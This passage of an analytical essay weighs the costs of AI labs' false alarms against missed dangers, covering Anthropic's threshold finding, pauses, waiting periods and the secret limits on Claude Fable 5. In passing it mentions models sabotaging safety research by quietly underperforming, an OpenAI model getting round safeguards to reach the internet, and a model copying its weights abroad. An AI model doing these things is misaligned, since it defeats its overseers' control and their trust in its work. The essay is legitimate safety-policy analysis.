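Both statements can be true because one is about a model and the other is about the company. Suppose a company's pace over three successive quarters is 1.6, 1.75 and 1.9 times its old pace. Its newest model has not doubled the pace. But if the trend continues, the pace will be more than double the old one next quarter, and a company that expects this has already met Anthropic's threshold.

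The two documents are consistent, but someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood. The finding is also hard to test because Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

### Had Anthropic missed it?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At double the old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in nearly eight months. The 2 November amendment supports this reading, because in it Anthropic admitted recognising an earlier acceleration late. It probably meant the speed-up that METR dates from October 2025.

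However, most people who had seen the private evidence doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. If it crossed in early October, the delay was about five weeks. In August, Anthropic had noted the possibility of crossing in a nonpublic version of the report, but its published finding was more confident than that analysis.

The measurements were also too imprecise to settle the question. If the errors in METR's main analysis follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was two or more. That calculation excludes uncertainty about the choice of tests, the baseline and AI's share. The public figures could also be misread as a company revising its estimates as the pace changed. Anthropic reported less than two in August and, by Mowshowitz's account, at least 1.5 in late September, and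 METR reported 1.9 in November. All three are consistent with a steady pace of 1.9.

A genuinely borderline result therefore explains most of what happened, including why people who had seen the same data disagreed, but it doesn't explain the wording of the public report. Anthropic could have published "just below two, and possibly above" without helping competitors, and METR's complaint that the public version understated the acceleration seems right.

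The episode could instead count as a warning that worked, because Anthropic declared the threshold met before any model could replace its researchers and while METR still rated the risk from the July models as low. Anthropic relied on the word "expect", which was evidently meant to allow a declaration before a doubling was observed. It noted in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", so waiting to observe a clear doubling would have meant acting late.

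The amount of notice depends on what the warning was for. Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude may be close to fully automating Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. If so, the company would have nearly 14 months from 10 November, and would have had more than 17 from a finding in mid-July. The warning was of very little use as notice that the pace had doubled, because METR had estimated five days earlier that it had roughly doubled already.

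Anthropic could have used the same provision in August, when one indicator was at 1.97 and it needed to expect only a slight further rise. To find that the threshold was not met, it had to believe either that the pace would level off just short of two or that AI was not responsible for enough of the speed-up. The second belief was reasonable in August, given the doubts about what had caused the 2025 speed-up. But under a "cannot rule out" rule, which OpenAI applied to Astra's cyberattack abilities, Anthropic would have declared the threshold met three months earlier, based on its own private report.

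### What an earlier finding would have changed

An August finding would probably not have changed the pace of progress much, because Anthropic's planned safeguards would not stop Claude from doing research. It would mainly have affected the development logs and the automated searches of them, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it hands more work to Claude, and the logs and searches are the part of the plan meant to prevent that. At September's rate, each month's delay could leave about 900,000 merged code changes without comprehensive logs.

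Anthropic also planned to study its models' internal workings for signs of dangerous goals, and to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) more effectively than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined, which pay outsiders to find such flaws. Starting in August would have given Anthropic three more months for this work, though it is uncertain how much of that time it would have used. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, so the finding did not put a finished set of safeguards into effect. If the finding had come in August, Anthropic might have held the same deliberations then and had the safeguards ready by now.

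Outside review would have changed the least. The policy calls for external scrutiny of the company's progress on these measures, but METR was already working inside Anthropic when the August report came out.

People outside the company stood to gain more. Twelve weeks passed between the August report and METR's two documents. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists who follow these companies closely were that wrong, officials with less information probably did no better. Reading the sentence about a factor of two in Anthropic's private report would have corrected their estimates in August.

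Governments did get another warning in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named AI's growing part in building its successors as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down. Governments that did not act on a direct appeal might not have acted on a technical finding either, but a finding, unlike an appeal, commits the company to something. On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay to its next big training run. If a finding in August had brought that delay forward, the miss would have meant losing three months of a slower pace as well as three months of better records. The policy did not require the delay, however, so the threshold alone gives no reason to think it would have come sooner.

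## What does a false alarm cost, and when is it worth paying?

Anthropic's delayed training run gives some idea of what a company pays to act on a warning. The delay was not a false alarm as far as anyone knows, but a company that wrongly concluded its model could automate AI research might take the same steps. The cost of that mistake has the same form as the cost of a miss:

*cost of a false alarm = losses after the false alarm − losses after a correct finding*

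The correct finding here is that the model lacks the capability, in which case the company would have carried on as before.

### Who pays

| Cost | Who bears it | What remains after the company withdraws the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slower use of the model inside the company | Its researchers, and later its customers | Work that finished later than it could have |
| Security and monitoring | The developer | Better security, which a later model may need anyway |
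| Ground lost to rivals | The developer, and the public if the rivals are less careful | A smaller lead |
| Delayed safety research | Everyone whom later models could harm | Less time to finish it before those models arrive |
| Delayed benefits, such as new medicines | The people who would have used them | Losses that nobody can make good |
| Less trust in warnings | Staff, governments and the public | A greater chance that people ignore a real warning |

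A false alarm wastes less money on security than on any other item. If a company would have needed the same controls a year later, it only bought them a year early.

The value of the lead a company loses by pausing is harder to estimate in money. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week pause if its rivals kept going and its own progress stopped completely.

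Whether the public should care about a false alarm depends on who takes the lead. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do various beneficial things. On that view, a false alarm that made Anthropic lose its position would harm other people too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If a mistaken pause had a one-in-twenty chance of handing over the lead, it would lower the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, which is a large loss.

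Any company can make this argument about itself, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. Amodei (2026) also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Losing some ground might therefore do a little good as well as harm.

The benefits delayed by a false alarm could be large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. If a false alarm delayed this research by a month, some patients would die who could have lived.

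KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about downsides like these. Grace calls the stakes of too much regulation "minuscule" next to the stakes of too little, and the same asymmetry applies to test results. Grace also doubts that a halt would last for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could do them so much good. This is a good answer to the fear of stopping forever, but a weaker one to the fear of losing the lead, because a company that resumes after a pause doesn't get its old position back.

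### The limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of Anthropic's precautions made its model less useful to some people outside the company. Claude Fable 5 is the generally available version of Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards. When a request set off its filters for cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 notified the user and passed the request to a less powerful model. For requests connected with building leading language models, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic instead limited Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user.

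The restriction was a precaution and did not depend on a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. METR's quick test that month suggested that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of use, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

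That is only three requests in 10,000, but the burden fell unevenly across users. Suppose one request in 1,000 came from people who build or study language models, and all the affected requests were theirs. They would have received deliberately weakened answers to 30% of their requests.

Secrecy made each false alarm more harmful. A researcher who gets a refusal can turn to another tool, but one who gets a subtly poor answer may spend days trying to make it work, pay for every attempt, and conclude that the idea was bad. People who study AI safety also train and debug language models, so a filter for those activities could easily flag their work.

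Anthropic backed down within days. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports its apology ("We made the wrong tradeoff") and its promise to make the limits visible. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and that the visible version would produce more false positives, with no date for reducing them. False positives would probably rise because a visible filter shows people trying to evade it which wording to avoid, so it has to flag a wider range of requests.

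The claim that a false alarm harms mainly the developer is therefore true only for some responses. Logging and better security barely affect outsiders. But when a company restricts what its customers can do, much of the harm falls on them, and they have no say in the decision. In this case the harm stayed small because users noticed the restriction and complained, and Anthropic could change it quickly, though a researcher could not recover weeks already wasted.

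### Could caution postpone the remedy?

A more serious objection to caution is that AI could do much of the work of making AI safe. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If a company restricts its best model because of a false alarm about automated research, it may also hold back the research that would make the next model safe, leaving everyone less prepared for the real danger.

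The evidence for this is promising but narrow. Anthropic's AI agents did far better than two human researchers at finding ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In another study, GPT-5 flagged nearly all the agents that cheated, but it also flagged a larger number that had not. In both cases, people had already decided what counted as success. Much of safety research lacks such a measure. For example, nobody can simply grade a claim that a model will keep behaving well once it is too capable for people to check.

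In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sets out the views of the AI Futures Project and calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Even allowing for those plans, Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (give it the goals its developers intend).

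But if AI really can do the work, whether a restriction helps depends on what else it slows down. In the following example, a danger is 18 months away at the old pace of progress, and the safety work needed to meet it would take 12 months. AI can double the speed of either.

| What happens | Danger arrives | Safety work finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction, and AI speeds up both | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months to spare |
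| No restriction, and AI speeds up only capabilities | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months too late |
| All companies stop using AI for any research | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months to spare |
| All companies stop using it for capabilities only | Month 18 | Month 6 | 12 months to spare |
| One company stops using it for any research, and its rivals carry on | Month 9 | Month 12 | 3 months too late |
| One company stops using it for capabilities only, and its rivals carry on | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months to spare |

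The objection is right about the fifth row, where the restriction slows safety work without delaying the danger. The example assumes that the careful company does all the safety work. The objection is wrong about the third row, because a slowdown that everyone joins also delays the danger, and safety researchers end up with more time than they had before. Exempting safety work from the restriction improves the outcome further, whether or not rivals join the slowdown.

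Anthropic's own waiting period includes this exemption. The wait applies only to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so staff can use a new model for safety research from the first day.

An exemption for safety research would be hard to apply because some work serves both safety and capabilities. A model might, for example, fix a bug in the code that trains every model, or make its successor better at following instructions. Researchers who want to use the new model would also have a reason to describe their projects as safety research.

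If the alarm was correct, an exemption for safety research also gives a model that the company doesn't fully trust the work where sabotage would do the most damage. The first two routes to catastrophic harm listed in Anthropic's February risk report both involve a model sabotaging safety research, either by quietly underperforming across much of it or by targeting particular projects. A company could reduce this risk by having people or older models check the results, but it would lose some of the speed gained from using the model.

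Amodei answers the objection differently in a September essay. When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei asked how anyone would use the extra time, since studying those models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On this argument, a company can make progress on safety without its next model because it has barely begun to learn from its current one.

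### What Anthropic's November pauses cost and what they bought

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several measures that show what a company gives up by being cautious and what it gains. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for capabilities research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety-related work.

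Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its model-weight security and alignment. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, although each falls less far behind the other when both delay within a few months of each other.

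Customers kept the models they already had, and investors seemed unworried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Many things besides a six-week delay affect a share price, but the rise gives no sign that investors saw the pauses as ruinous.

Several people have estimated how much time the measures gain, using the AI Futures Project's models of how AI automates its own development. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies maintain them throughout that process.

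| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
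| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The figures for dangerous capabilities and automation are Lifland's medians, and they have a wide spread. The superintelligence estimates come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

Delaying training by six weeks puts off the danger only briefly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime. The run that starts in January should therefore be better than the one that would have started in November. The estimated postponement of 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low, is only about 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay.

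By the same reasoning, if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic can't have lost six weeks of research progress to its rivals, though its next product may still be late. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay set Anthropic back at all, since the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training anyway.

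The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If the company uses them to make its model weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worthwhile even if it did not postpone the danger at all.

A waiting period, by contrast, interrupts the loop with every new model. Researchers have to keep using the previous model, though Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. At that rate, gaining the extra year that Amodei hopes for would require a wait of nearly six months per model. The wait would probably have to be even longer, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day than the 14-day one.

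Amodei proposes an initial legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially, and describes Anthropic's 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait close to worthless. In Häggström's hypothetical scenario, six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, and the waits add up to only 84 days. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, partly because it gives Anthropic practice at a technique it may need to use for longer.

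### The break-even probability

A company with an uncertain test result has to weigh these prices against the cost of a miss. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the company responds, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × M. It should respond when the second is larger, which works out as:

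*respond if p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1/11, or about 9%. A company that thought there was a one-in-eight chance that its model was dangerous should therefore respond, even though the alarm would probably be false. If late detection quadruples the harm of a miss, because the missed capability speeds up later ones, the break-even probability falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%.

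| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Respond if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 9% |
| 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% |

The losses from both errors can grow. If progress doubles in speed, a company that stops for six weeks because of a false alarm gives up what would have been 12 weeks of progress at the old pace. In the fourth row, the loss from each error has quadrupled and the break-even is back at 9%. Compounding justifies more caution only if it increases the loss from a miss faster than the loss from a false alarm.

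The cost of a miss in this formula includes only harm that a response would have prevented. Suppose a miss leads to losses of 10, but rivals will soon cause nine-tenths of them whatever this company does. Then *M* is 1, and the company should respond only if the model is more likely than not to have the capability. Estimates like Lifland's matter because they help show how much harm a response would prevent. A pause that delays the danger by three days prevents little harm unless the company uses the time well, though it may also cost little.

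Nobody has measured the 10-to-1 ratio, and people who expect a catastrophe would put it much higher. At 1,000 to 1, a company should respond to any probability above 0.1%, and no existing test could show that the probability is lower than that. Accepting that ratio in effect means restricting every advanced model, regardless of its test results.

### When the alarm never stops

Even the 2.4% rule could leave the alarm on permanently. Suppose that one in ten of a company's new models is dangerous. Its test flags 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones, which is respectable given how noisy such tests are near a threshold. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

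| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Clean | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |

A clean result leaves a 2.7% chance of danger, which is still above the 2.4% threshold for responding. The company would therefore respond whatever the result, so it could skip the test. Under the 9% rule, the company would not respond after a clean result.

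On these numbers, a permanent alarm is the right choice. Out of ten models, the company would restrict nine harmless ones, for a total loss of 9, and avoid one miss that would have caused a loss of 40. Anyone who objects has to show that the losses don't simply add up like this.

There are two good reasons to think they don't. First, the ninth false alarm does more harm than the first. If each one halted all research for six weeks, nine would take 54 weeks, and no American company has a lead that long over its American rivals. Well before the ninth, the company would have fallen behind, and its restrictions would no longer apply to the most advanced models.

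False alarms also make people stop listening. Suppose the nine false alarms come first and everyone responds to them, so that by the time the real one arrives, there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone acts. The expected loss is then 9 for the false alarms plus 80% of 40 for the miss, or 41 in total, slightly more than the 40 the company would lose with no alarm at all. These figures are invented, but they show how much the value of an alarm depends on how quickly AI developers or governments lose faith in warnings, which nobody has measured.

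### Graded responses and retesting

So far the company could only do nothing or respond in full. With a range of responses, it can take the less burdensome steps on weak evidence and save the most burdensome for strong evidence. In the following example, each step includes those above it. The company loses very little by monitoring if the alarm is false, but monitoring prevents only a fifth of the harm from a miss, whereas a halt prevents all of it.

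| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Share of the harm it prevents | Worth taking above (miss costs 10) | Worth taking above (miss costs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging and closer monitoring | 0.02 | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Limits on use for capabilities research | 0.2 | 50% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Halt to development | 1 | 100% | 14% | 4% |

Each break-even compares a step with the one before it. If a miss costs 10, moving from limits to a halt costs an extra 0.8 and prevents an extra 5, so it is worthwhile above a probability of 0.8/5.8, or about 14%. When a halt was the only option, the break-even was 9%. A halt is harder to justify when cheaper responses are available, because they already prevent some of the harm.

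The test result now affects the company's decision again, even if the loss from a miss is 40. The company would halt development after a flag, when the chance of danger is 31%. After a clean result, the chance is 2.7%, so the company would only log the model's work and limit its use in research.

Retesting can then allow the company to relax its response. If a second test makes its errors independently, only 4% of dangerous models would pass both, and the chance that a model with two clean results is dangerous falls to about 0.7%. The company could lift its limits on research and keep the logs. If the two tests disagree, the chance returns to the original 10%. METR's evaluations typically take one to two weeks, so a second test would take much less time than a six-week halt.

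Anthropic's 14-day wait already has some of these features. It is short, it ends without anyone having to declare the model safe, and it covers only one use of the model. Because it applies to every model that advances the frontier, it doesn't depend on a test result, so it can't be a false alarm in the usual sense or reduce people's trust in warnings. The AI Futures Project favours a similar kind of rule, a cap on the computing power companies can use for AI research, over blocking models that reach capability thresholds. However, such rules also slow down harmless models.

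Graded responses have two weaknesses. If the second test shares the first one's poor tools or faulty grader, the chance that the model is dangerous stays at 2.7% no matter how many clean results the company collects. The company also has to repeat the process for each new model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. At that pace, a company that took seven weeks to clear each model would have its restrictions in force most of the time.

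The cheap steps can also make a company think it has dealt with the danger when it hasn't. Logs record what a model did but don't stop it. In the example, if the company's limits prevent only 10% of the harm rather than the 50% it assumed, it should have halted development at a much lower probability than 14%.

An easily reversed response, such as monitoring, may not be enough when the harm is hard to reverse. A company can start by monitoring a model and halt development a week later. If the model spent that week on ordinary research, little is lost. But if it copied its weights to a server in another country, halting development won't bring them back. The first response to possible autonomous replication therefore has to combine monitoring with barriers, such as blocks on large data transfers out of the computers that hold the weights. These barriers disrupt ordinary work much less than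 a halt does, so a company can reasonably keep them in place even if every alarm turns out to be false.
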